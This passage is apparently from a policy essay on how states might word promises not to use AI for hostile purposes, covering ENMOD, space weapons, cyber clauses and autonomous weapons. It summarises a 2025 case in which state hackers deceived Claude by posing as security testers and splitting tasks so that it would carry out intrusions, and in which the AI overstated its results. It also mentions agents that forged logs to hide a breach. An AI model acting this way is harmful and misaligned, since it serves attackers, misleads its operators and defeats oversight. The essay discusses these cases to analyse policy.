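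Jarose traces the wording of the threshold to the office of the US Secretary of Defense, which in 1974 set it as the minimum scale for any convention, apparently because officials wanted to keep making fog and rain for tactical purposes. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, other delegations tried to clarify or remove the threshold, both in the original talks and at the later review conferences, but never reached consensus.

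Diplomats have disagreed about how much the threshold permits. Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat, complained that it left techniques with more limited effects legal. A Dutch delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 1976 that he had looked for hostile acts the convention would permit and found very few, such as clearing fog or diverting a creek near a border. The delegate may have been right about the physical environment. But a similar threshold in an assurance about AI would permit far more, because a break-in at a foreign ministry doesn't affect a wide area, can be over in an hour and may damage nothing.

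### The argument over "technique"

Lawyers still disagree about which acts ENMOD covers. On the narrow reading, which most scholars have accepted, a state breaks it only by using nature itself as the weapon, so setting off an earthquake would count but burning down a forest would not. The understandings seem to support this, since their examples include earthquakes, tsunamis, cyclones and changes in the ozone layer. The preamble also refers to "new means of warfare". However, nobody can produce a tsunami on demand, so ENMOD forbids very little on this reading, and the legal scholar Emily Crawford has called it a "toothless tiger".

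Jarose argues that any method counts, however simple, if a state uses it deliberately to change the environment. The list of examples is expressly incomplete, so it is not a definition. The American delegate explained at the time that it contains results that would always break the convention. One of them, "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", needs no advanced science.

Herbicides are the strongest evidence for the broad reading of ENMOD. In 1976 the British delegate asked whether the draft would forbid using them to upset a region's ecology, and the American delegate said yes, if the effects were large enough. The parties adopted that answer at the 1992 review conference. Spraying a forest from the air is low technology, and it kills plants directly without setting off any natural force. Jarose reasons that if herbicides count, nothing in the text excludes fires or floods. She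 would apply ENMOD to the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam in 2023, if Russia did it intentionally, and possibly to China's construction of military islands on coral reefs.

She is convincing about herbicides but less so about other low-technology methods, which the 1992 conference discussed without reaching agreement. Some governments held that ENMOD covered exotic future technologies and also herbicides. Canada's delegate rightly criticised this position as inconsistent, but governments can hold inconsistent positions for a long time. The ICRC's May 2026 factsheet, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, mentions herbicides and ecological balance but still describes ENMOD as a ban on using the environment as a means of warfare. Almost fifty years after the convention opened for signature, a government that flooded a valley would have a respectable legal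 defence.

Drafters of an AI assurance could easily repeat this mistake by illustrating the promise only with the most frightening cases, such as the collapse of a national power grid or an attack by thousands of autonomous drones. Adding a few ordinary examples would prevent an assurer accused years later of disabling one port's cranes from citing the list to argue that the parties had only catastrophes in mind.

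ENMOD's parties also promise not to "assist, encourage or induce" any other state to do what the convention forbids. The drafters of an AI assurance might copy this clause unchanged, and it would then ban lending models to an ally that is attacking another state.

### How far states joined and invoked it

The General Assembly approved ENMOD in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. It now has 78 parties, fewer than half of the UN's members, though they include the United States, Russia and China. Sixteen of the 48 states that signed it never ratified it.

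The parties to the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) have hardly used it. After Iraq set fire to oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War, Argentina called this a clear-cut example of what ENMOD forbids, but Iraq was not a party. Any party may complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto action against itself. No party had made a formal complaint by the time Jarose published her study in 2024. The parties have held two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. Ten parties can call a third, but when the UN asked in 2013, fewer than ten supported one, according to the ICRC.

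Nobody has waged war with the weather since ENMOD, but the treaty may not be the reason. American officials had already concluded in private that weather modification had limited military value and that giving up such research would be no great loss. Washington was much less willing to give up other kinds of environmental warfare. In the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025), a shorter version of her argument, Jarose says that international law is often largely an honour system, and that a clear legal rule can still deter a state if others are willing to speak out. That may be so, but ENMOD offers little evidence either way, because its parties mostly gave up things they couldn't do or didn't need, whereas an assurer would be promising not to use AI it already has.

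### Object: the search for a definition of "space weapon"

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It defines what is forbidden by the type of weapon, and this works for the same reason that nuclear pledges do. Diplomats have tried for decades to extend the ban to other weapons in space but have never agreed on what a space weapon is.

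Space weapons are hard to define because almost any spacecraft could damage another. A satellite that can steer can ram another, and one that can dock with a broken satellite to refuel it could also dock with a rival's and snap off the antenna. A definition that includes everything capable of causing damage would therefore ban repair craft and much else. Limiting it to spacecraft built to cause damage would make it depend on purpose, which an inspector cannot determine by looking at the satellite.

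China and Russia proposed a treaty in 2008, and revised it in 2014, that defined a weapon in space as an object produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the draft would let states go on building ground-launched missiles that hit satellites. China had fired one at its own weather satellite in 2007, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit.

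Several governments then stopped trying to define a space weapon. In April 2022, five months after Russia blew up one of its own satellites, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth. That December, more than 150 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on others to make the same commitment, while Russia and China voted against it.

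This pledge needs no definition of a space weapon because it rules out only one act. That act is hard to hide, since radars in several countries can count the debris. But the pledge covers very little. A state can keep it and still own the missiles, test them against an empty point in space, and jam or blind other countries' satellites. Because the pledge applies only to tests, it doesn't forbid shooting down an enemy's satellite in a war.

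Jarose suggests that ENMOD might cover part of the gap. A state that destroyed a satellite to fill an orbit with debris would be changing outer space for a hostile purpose, and Brazil made a similar argument at the UN in 2023. But a satellite broken up by a missile is not much like an artificial earthquake, so the argument works only if ENMOD is read broadly.

Few hostile uses of AI are as visible as a shattered satellite. A blackout is more visible than most, so it is a fairly easy test for the five kinds of line.

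### One blackout, five lines

Suppose a company in the assurer's country sells a model that finds flaws in power-grid software. Utilities in both countries buy it to check their own systems, and the assurer's army buys it too. In March the army's copy finds a flaw in a type of controller that the recipient's substations use. The officers don't tell the manufacturer. In June they use the flaw to get into the recipient's grid, and in November, with a general's approval, they cut off power to a city and its surroundings, about 600 square kilometres, for nine hours.

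A promise that names a forbidden object might bar the assurer from using "AI cyberweapons". That would cover software built for attack, but not the model used in this blackout, which the company built and sold as a safety tool. The drafters could widen the object to any model able to find flaws in grid software. A flat ban on using such models would cover the army's use, but it would also stop the assurer's own utilities from using them to check their equipment, and it would probably extend to ordinary coding assistants. If the drafters then limit the ban to use "against the recipient", that phrase almost entirely determines what is forbidden, and naming the object adds little.

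A definition based on purpose works better, at least in principle. Following the Chemical Weapons Convention, the assurer could promise not to use AI on the kind of software that runs the recipient's grid, except to protect systems with their owner's consent or to do research that it reports to the manufacturer. This promise would cover the blackout in November, the intrusion in June and even the decision in March to keep the flaw secret. But the evidence of purpose is in the army's files. If asked about the March decision, the officers could say that their own bases use the same controllers and that they were still deciding how to protect them.

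A treaty that allows only listed purposes also forbids any harmless use its drafters forgot to list. A state university that used a model to study how storms spread failures through neighbouring power grids might be in breach even if it harmed no one. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by also permitting "other peaceful purposes". The same wording in an AI treaty would protect the university, but it would also give the army another excuse for studying those grids.

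An effect test is based on the damage done, regardless of any excuses. If it borrowed ENMOD's definitions, the blackout would count as widespread, since it covered several hundred square kilometres, but not as long-lasting. Whether nine hours without power is severe would depend on what happened in the hospitals. The assurer has broken its promise if the test requires any one of these three effects, but not if it requires all three. Neither version covers anything before November, so the recipient would have had no grounds for complaint even though the army could have cut the power at any time from June onwards.

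An effect test alone also forbids some innocent accidents. For example, the recipient's utility might hire the company to test its network, and the test might accidentally cause the same nine-hour blackout. ENMOD would not forbid this because the use was not hostile, so its effect test also depends on a purpose test.

A line drawn by target would put the recipient's power grid off limits to AI-assisted operations. It would cover the intrusion in June as well as the blackout, and nobody would have to measure the damage. But it would miss any target the drafters left out, so the army could cause the same blackout by shutting down the gas pipeline that feeds the city's power station. Without an exception for consent, the promise would also forbid the test the utility had paid for. In a war, it would stop the assurer from cutting the power to a radar station, which the law of armed conflict may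 allow. The assurer's generals would call that a wrongful restriction, while the recipient might say it was why they asked for the promise.

Drawing the line by manner of use works worst. If the rule requires a person to approve every attack, the general's approval makes the blackout permissible. The rule would forbid an AI agent from cutting the power by itself, but it might also forbid a defensive program from shutting down a server in the recipient's country within a second of detecting an attack from it, before any officer could respond.

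For this case, a combination works better than any of the five alone. The assurer could promise not to use AI to enter or disrupt the recipient's power grid without the operator's consent, however small the damage. A consent test would rule out most of the same uses as a purpose test, and consent is much easier to prove because the parties can check whether the recipient's own utility signed a contract. The promise would forbid the intrusion and the blackout but allow the paid test. It would not cover the model's examination of a controller on the army's own premises in March. It would also protect only the power grid, so the negotiators would need another sentence for the pipeline, and more for the ports, the banks and the election offices.

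## Cyberattacks carried out with AI

Journalists call almost any hostile act against a computer a cyberattack, from stealing emails to wrecking a power station. Lawyers who work on armed conflict use the word much more narrowly. In its 2026 statement on the subject, one of the newest from any country, the Government of Slovenia applies it to operations that someone could reasonably expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. If an assurer promised only "no cyberattacks with AI", its generals could take this to ban only sabotage, while the recipient's voters could think it banned all hacking.

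### Four acts that look alike

A promise about cyberattacks has to distinguish four acts:

1. Finding a flaw. Somebody discovers a mistake in a program that would let an outsider in. They can do this on their own copy of the program, without touching anyone else's computers.
2. Entering a network. An outsider gets into a system without its operator's consent.
3. Leaving code there for later. The intruder installs a program or creates a spare account, so that they can come back or shut something down on command.
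4. Causing damage. Equipment breaks, data disappears or a service stops.

An army that blacks out a city may do all four over several months. A defender who discovers the intruder halfway through can tell only that someone has broken in, which looks the same as espionage. The intruder's government may not yet have decided whether to read the files or cut the power.

Code left for later use, which specialists call "pre-positioned", is the hardest of the four acts to classify. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, had spent years inside the networks of US energy, water and transport operators. Nothing had broken, so the agencies had to infer the group's purpose. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, partly because its choice of targets did not look like ordinary spying. China denied any involvement.

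### When damage counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The International Court of Justice has held that this applies whatever weapon a state uses, so the ban can cover attacks carried out with a computer program. But the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, according to *Use of force*, a legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Lawyers therefore need a way to tell which cyber operations are enough like armed force to fall under the ban.

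Most governments that have published a view use the scale-and-effects test. An operation counts as force if it does about as much harm as a conventional use of force would. The phrase comes from the International Court's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study that international lawyers wrote at the Estonian centre's invitation, applies it to cyber operations and lists eight factors that governments are likely to weigh:

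- Severity: how much harm the operation does, above all to people and property.
- Immediacy: how soon the harm appears, since slow harm leaves time to negotiate.
- Directness: how few steps lie between the operation and the harm.
- Invasiveness: how far the operation reaches into systems that the victim tried to protect.
- Measurability: how easily the victim can put a figure on the harm.
- Military character: whether the operation has a connection with armed forces.
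- State involvement: how closely a government took part.
- Presumptive legality: whether the act resembles something that international law generally leaves alone, such as propaganda.

Cyberattacks that cause physical harm are easy to classify as uses of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) gives three examples from Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department: triggering a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam to cause a flood, and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control. The paper also cites Michael Schmitt, a co-author of the Tallinn Manual, who holds that physical harm to people or property is enough by itself and that minor inconvenience never is.

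States disagree more about cyberattacks that cause no physical damage. An AI agent could, for example, freeze every bank account in the recipient's country for a week without damaging any machines. France (2019), Ireland (2023) and Slovenia (2026) all accept that an operation without physical effects may be a use of force. Ireland mentions serious impairment of critical infrastructure, and Slovenia treats the deliberate targeting of such infrastructure as a valuable indicator. Italy (2021) calls the question controversial, though it sees a case for including the interruption of essential services. Israel (2020) ties force to expected physical damage, injury or death, and says only that there may be room to look at other harm later. Freezing the accounts would have a fair chance of counting as force under Ireland's position, but not much of one under Israel's.

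Governments almost never call a cyber operation a use of force. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on the use of force. Germany said in the same year that the vast majority of malicious cyber operations fall outside the ban. A promise of "no AI-enabled force" would therefore barely restrict the state making it and would leave the other state exposed to nearly all hacking.

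There is another reason to keep the word "force" out of an assurance. Most NATO members distinguish a use of force from an armed attack, which is graver and gives the victim a right to fight back. The United States does not, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a report on a 2026 study from the Estonian centre. If a US assurance used the word "force", any breach would entitle the recipient, under US doctrine, to respond with weapons.

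The scale-and-effects test also can't show whether anyone used AI, because it is designed to apply regardless of the means used, while a non-use assurance concerns one specific means. Drafters could use the test to set a threshold for harm, but they would still need a separate rule for AI's role in causing that harm.

### Whether breaking in is already unlawful

Most hacking does too little harm to count as force, so the legal debate is mainly about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and the computers there. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) argues that sovereignty is the only legal issue raised by the vast majority of hostile state operations.

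Governments disagree about how serious a cyber operation must be to violate sovereignty. France objects to "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems by another state, and Iran takes a similar view of unlawful intrusion, as the CCDCOE records. The Czech Republic wants a threshold, arguing that an official who reads a public website hosted abroad during a criminal investigation does not violate another state's sovereignty. Denmark would in some cases count a loss of functionality, or the alteration or deletion of data, as a violation. Slovenia says that intrusions affecting data or services essential to government "may" qualify.

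Britain goes furthest the other way, treating sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule that a state can violate. ComplexDiscovery reports that the United States gives this view some support. Under the British view, an assurer that secretly enters the network of a recipient's ministry and damages nothing has probably not violated any rule of sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* suggests that the hesitant governments like the freedom of action this leaves them.

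A state can't rely on existing law to keep intruders out of its networks, so a promise not to enter them would give it something new. The United States is one of the states most likely to make such a promise, and doing so would mean giving up a freedom it has been careful to keep at the UN.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Norm 13(f) is the closest thing to an existing promise not to attack a power grid. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) reprints it with a commentary. The wording is easiest to follow in pieces:

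- "A State should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" (ICT is information and communications technology). The word is "should", because the norm does not bind anyone.
- "contrary to its obligations under international law". This makes the norm almost circular, since it discourages only what is already unlawful. The experts confirm that norms do not limit action that international law otherwise permits.
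- "that intentionally damages critical infrastructure". An accident is outside the norm, and so is an intruder who gets in and waits.
- "or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". This covers a shutdown that leaves every machine intact, so the norm avoids the dispute over physical damage.
- "to provide services to the public". A military network that serves only the army is probably outside the norm.

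The norm doesn't list the infrastructure it protects. The experts mention health care, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections, but each state decides for itself what is critical. That is harmless in a voluntary text, but in a binding assurance it would let the recipient extend the promise by declaring even minor infrastructure critical.

Pre-positioned code gets little attention. Under norm 13(i), states should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology products, and the experts suggest that governments could prohibit such functions domestically. The norm mainly concerns back doors that manufacturers build in or suppliers add, so it fits poorly with code that an intruder leaves in a finished network.

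States now discuss the norms in the UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that held its first substantive session in July 2026. It works by consensus, so any government can block a decision. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes how the previous round of talks, from 2021 to 2025, split between states that wanted to put the existing norms into practice and a smaller group, including Russia, that wanted a binding treaty. South Africa and Bangladesh were among the states that wanted to update the norms for AI, but no new norm won consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* concludes that the same division continues in the new forum.

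The UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity is moving toward discussing AI. In July the European Union asked for practical work on AI's effects on cybersecurity, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, and the forum's chair also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. Two thematic groups will first meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and officials hope to use them to discuss specific threats in more detail. But the groups are informal and can't settle anything by themselves. An assurance between two governments would need only their agreement, which is one reason a recipient might prefer it to waiting for the UN.

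### What an AI-run intrusion looks like

The most detailed public account of a state using AI to hack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, using its coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

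People chose the targets. The AI then looked for flaws, broke into systems, moved through them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence, doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The AI's reports also overstated its results by listing passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check them.

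In the clearest known case of a government handing a hacking campaign to an AI agent, Anthropic describes theft but no sabotage. The campaign would therefore not have broken a promise against AI-enabled damage, however broadly the drafters defined damage. A promise that covered only successful break-ins would also have excluded most of the campaign, since most of the roughly 30 attempts seem to have failed.

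Human approval is also a poor test of whether an attack counts as using AI. People authorised the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take, so under the decision test this group hardly used AI. Under the simpler rule, the attack counts because AI was running, which is the sensible result here.

The campaign also shows how closely spying is linked to pre-positioning. Anthropic found evidence that once the group had collected what it wanted, it passed its continuing access to other teams, whose intentions are unknown. A clause that permitted entry for spying but forbade it for sabotage would have to distinguish between two uses of the same access.

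The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and they split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude's records alone would not have shown whether this was an attack or an honest security test. The targets, however, could have said at once that they had hired nobody to test them, which is a good argument for a rule based on consent.

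Finally, a Chinese group used an American model. A promise that covered only "the assurer's AI" would let an assurer carry out cyberattacks with someone else's AI.

AI systems have become much better at cyberattacks since 2025. By September 2026, Washington was worried that China might build a model to match Anthropic's Mythos, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Mythos can both find security flaws and exploit them, and drafters should treat these as separate abilities. If a clause forbade only the use of flaws that AI had discovered, the state giving the assurance could have its staff find flaws and still use the model to exploit them.

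A clause against using AI to look for flaws would be a mistake, because defenders need to find them too. Anthropic has given Mythos to power, water and hospital operators in more than 15 countries, according to a headline on ComplexDiscovery. The recipient's own utilities might benefit if the assurer's companies share what they find. A recipient that wanted some protection at this stage could ask the assurer to report flaws in listed equipment to the manufacturer, although intelligence agencies would resist giving up the ones they hoped to use.

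The Hugging Face breach shows why the use of AI in an attack may be hard to prove. The Jerusalem Post reported that the OpenAI agents that carried out the breach also tried to hide their actions by forging logs. A rule that depends on whether AI was running needs accurate records, so someone would have to keep those records where the agents could not reach them.

One American idea for talks with China was to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign through activity on its own service, which suggests that this could help. But when an army runs its own copy of a model on its own computers, no outside company is monitoring how it is used.

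### Three possible clauses

An assurer could promise not to use AI to damage critical infrastructure, not to use it to damage anything, or not to use it to break into computer systems. The table shows which acts each promise would forbid the assurer from carrying out with AI.

| Act | No damage to critical infrastructure | No damage at all | No intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw in its own copy of the recipient's grid software | No | No | No |
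| Enters a ministry's network and copies files | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves dormant code in a power station | No | No | Yes |
| Breaks in and erases a carmaker's designs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks in and cuts off a city's power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floods a bank's website with traffic until customers can't use it | Yes, if banks are on the list | Yes, if a lost service counts as damage | No |

The infrastructure clause would be the easiest to obtain. Governments have accepted the idea at the UN for over a decade, and an assurer at peace with the recipient has little reason to black out its cities. To improve on norm 13(f), the drafters would have to make the promise binding, agree on a fixed list of protected services and drop the norm's reference to existing legal obligations. The promise would then hold even in a lawful war, as China's nuclear pledge does. Military planners would object,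 but they could still use missiles, so the concession would be easier for them to accept and less valuable to the recipient.

The bigger weakness of the infrastructure clause is that it prohibits only actual damage. The assurer could plant code in every substation in the recipient's country without breaking the clause. It might even let the recipient find some of the code before a difficult negotiation. Adding "or threaten to damage" would help only if the threat were explicit, and pre-positioned code can put pressure on the recipient without an explicit threat.

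If states promise to cause no AI-enabled damage at all, they do not need to agree on which targets are critical. The promise also covers attacks that do little harm individually but a lot in total. For example, AI agents could delay wages at a thousand small firms on the same day. No single firm would be on a list of critical targets or suffer harm resembling a use of force, but each incident would breach the promise.

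Drafters would need to define damage carefully because governments disagree on how to treat data. Slovenia doesn't regard data as an object, though it considers some operations against data unlawful, and several other NATO members think the question needs more work. Drafters could avoid this disagreement by forbidding the assurer to delete, alter or block access to anything on the recipient's systems.

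A more serious objection is that a strict ban on damage would hinder law enforcement. If a criminal gang in the recipient's country locked the files of the assurer's hospitals and demanded a ransom, the ban would stop the assurer from using AI to disable the gang's servers. An exception could build on the UN norms, under which a state that learns of such activity on its territory should take reasonable steps against it. The assurer could be allowed to act if it had notified the recipient and the recipient had done nothing within an agreed time. However, without tight limits on which machines the assurer could target, states would often use the exception as an excuse for attacks.

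Only the intrusion clause would have covered the 2025 campaign. It applies as soon as someone enters a system without the operator's consent, when the target can still remove the code and complain. Nobody has to guess whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. France's view of sovereignty already comes close to this rule. The clause would need an addition to cover flooding a website with traffic, which does harm without entering a system.

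The main objection to the intrusion clause is that states might not sign it or keep to it. States generally tolerate spying, and hacking is now one of the main ways they spy, so the assurer would give up using AI in a large part of its intelligence work. It would also be tempted to cheat, since a careful intruder may never be noticed. If the recipient did discover an intrusion, it would have to either ignore a clear breach or abandon the whole bargain over an act that most governments regard as routine.

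A narrower ban would keep most of the benefit. The assurer could promise not to use AI to enter the systems that physically run the recipient's power, water, transport and hospitals. The assurer would lose little intelligence, because those systems hold few diplomatic secrets and studying them closely mostly teaches an intruder how to switch them off. The recipient would be protected from the most dangerous pre-positioned code. Telecommunications and banking are harder to include, because spies have strong reasons to enter those systems. An assurer may accept only a ban on damaging them.

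### Doing the same thing without AI

An assurer that promises not to damage a grid with AI may still damage it without AI. In December 2015, before advanced AI existed, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. The same outage caused with AI would have harmed those customers just as much. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

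The usual reply is that AI greatly increases how much a team can do. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work in the 2025 campaign, the same team working by hand might have managed three to six targets instead of about 30. The estimate is crude, but it shows a ban on AI could limit the number of attacks even if it prevented no particular one. That limit would do little for a recipient worried about a few hackers, but it would be more useful to one that fears an assurer could attack every utility in the country in the same week.

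The reply does not address proof, which may be the worse problem. After a blackout, the recipient would have to show who was responsible and then that AI took part. Even showing who was responsible is difficult. Kyle Chan warns in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that a group could disguise an attack on one country so that it appears to come from another. As evidence that AI took part, Anthropic could point to thousands of requests on its own service, made at rates no human could match. A victim would see only the traffic that reached its network, and ordinary automated tools can also be very fast. The assurer could therefore admit to causing the blackout and still deny that it had broken its promise.

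For damage to critical infrastructure, the best solution is to write the clause without mentioning AI. The assurer would promise not to damage the listed services by any cyber means. This promise is only slightly broader than one limited to AI, because by late 2026 a capable state would probably use AI somewhere in any serious operation. The recipient would then have to prove only who carried out the attack.

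Without the word "AI", a general intrusion clause would commit the assurer to giving up hacking for espionage altogether, which no major power is likely to do. If the word stays in, the assurer's agencies can keep spying at the pace of their human staff but can't use ten thousand AI agents to hack every ministry at once. The recipient would often be unable to prove a breach, but an assurer might conceivably make this promise.

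## Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted military force

A government gives up little by promising never to sabotage another country's power grid by any cyber means, but it gives up much more by promising never to use armed force. It would therefore probably want its military clause to cover only force that involves AI. The drafters then have to decide how much AI must be involved for the clause to apply. The narrowest choice is to cover only autonomous weapons, which governments have been trying to define for more than a decade.

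### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a supervisor could stop. The directive separately classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

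The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses almost the same core sentence. It explains that once someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its surroundings match a generalised description of a target, so its user can't know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

The third definition comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reprints the wording, which covers any mix of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can, without an operator stepping in, identify, select and attack a target with fatal results.

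Before the experts adopted this text, their chair read out the group's understanding of it, which a United Nations transcript records. Under that understanding, a system's capabilities matter, regardless of its main function or the purpose its makers intended. The group had rejected proposals based on either.

All three definitions depend on the word "select", whose meaning is unsettled. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of an operator who tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain description. The operator selects the category, and the weapon then selects a particular vehicle within it. If "selecting a target" includes both steps, even a highly autonomous weapon doesn't do all of it alone.

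The phrase "operating together" causes a different difficulty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, had required a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been outside the definition, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one. EJIL: Talk! questions this, since modern forces link many sensors and computers to many weapons, and the combination that finds and hits a target can change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, any part of such a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to one.

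### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The September description is not legally binding. It belongs to a set of "elements of an instrument" that the experts adopted by consensus after three years of work, and Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report significantly watered down. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and its preparatory meetings, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute but still considered the elements a solid basis for negotiation. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

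The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide their next steps. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, the last day, the text had also lost the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

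Two governments that wanted a non-use assurance could copy the September description into their own agreement without waiting for this process, though they would have to resolve the ambiguities themselves. Russia and China have both welcomed the report that contains the description.

### A drone that loses its link

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. It said some drones lost their signal and continued with the help of AI. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam radio links heavily, so a drone that can finish its mission alone is very useful to them.

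Suppose an assurer sends an armed drone against crewed missile launchers in the recipient's country, and jamming cuts its link to the operator before the strike. Whether the drone is an autonomous weapon depends on what the operator had already done, what the drone's software can do, and which definition is used. The table shows the most likely answers.

| Before the link failed | US directive | ICRC | UN experts |
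|---|---|---|---|
| The operator marked one launcher, and the drone can only follow that one | No | No | No |
| The operator marked a convoy of six launchers, and the drone picks one | Probably not | Arguably | Probably not |
| The operator told the drone to search 20 square kilometres for launchers of this type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator marked one launcher, but the drone also has a search mode that its commanders have never authorised | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |

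The marked convoy is hard to classify because a person chose the group but the drone chose which vehicle to hit. The US directive describes a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls the department's interpretation of this phrase unclear, but suggests it could cover a drone that recognises a particular formation. The chair of the UN talks used a similar example, distinguishing a formation that the attackers have identified from a category that the system searches. Under the ICRC's wording, the convoy drone looks more autonomous because its operator doesn't know which launcher it will hit.

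The definitions differ most clearly on a drone with a search mode that its commanders have not authorised. The UN experts' test is capability, so the drone counts as an autonomous weapon even if it never uses that mode. Just Security interprets the US test as requiring a weapon to be both able and authorised to select targets, which would exclude the drone.

The 2012 text of the US Department of Defense directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft would not attack targets that no operator had selected if the communications link was lost. Under that rule, a drone that loses its link while flying toward a launcher its operator selected may continue to that launcher, but may not pick another if the first has driven away.

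After the strike, the recipient has some wreckage and a burnt launcher. These could look the same whether the operator marked the launcher or told the drone to search, and the assurer holds the orders that would show which happened. Investigators who recovered the software might at least be able to show that the drone could search. The capability test is therefore the best of the three for a recipient that has to prove a breach.

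A clause based on capability would also cover many weapons that the assurer considers ordinary. One software update could turn a whole fleet of drones into autonomous weapons. The clause would probably also cover Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980. Sari describes how it searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires without an operator's input, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. No navy would promise to switch off its defences when the recipient's aircraft attacked, so the clause needs an exemption for guns like this.

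### Most military AI only advises

Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Sari attributes much of the recent automation of targeting to these systems. Autonomous weapons will probably do only the last part of targeting for the foreseeable future, because a deployed weapon has much less processing capacity than a headquarters.

Final approval is a small part of choosing targets. Under NATO's procedure, staff begin with a pool of possible targets and narrow it in stages until someone approves a few. Suppose AI reduces 50,000 buildings and vehicles to 300, and a colonel removes 20 of those. A person has approved all 280 remaining targets, but software did nearly all the narrowing.

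The best-known case comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants, described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony that the army disputes, and it may not have been typical.

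American officials have spoken more openly about what AI does but said less about how long people take to check its results. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition software had helped find targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Moore said people checked the results. In an earlier exercise, software that recommended an order of attack and the best weapon often did worse than people.

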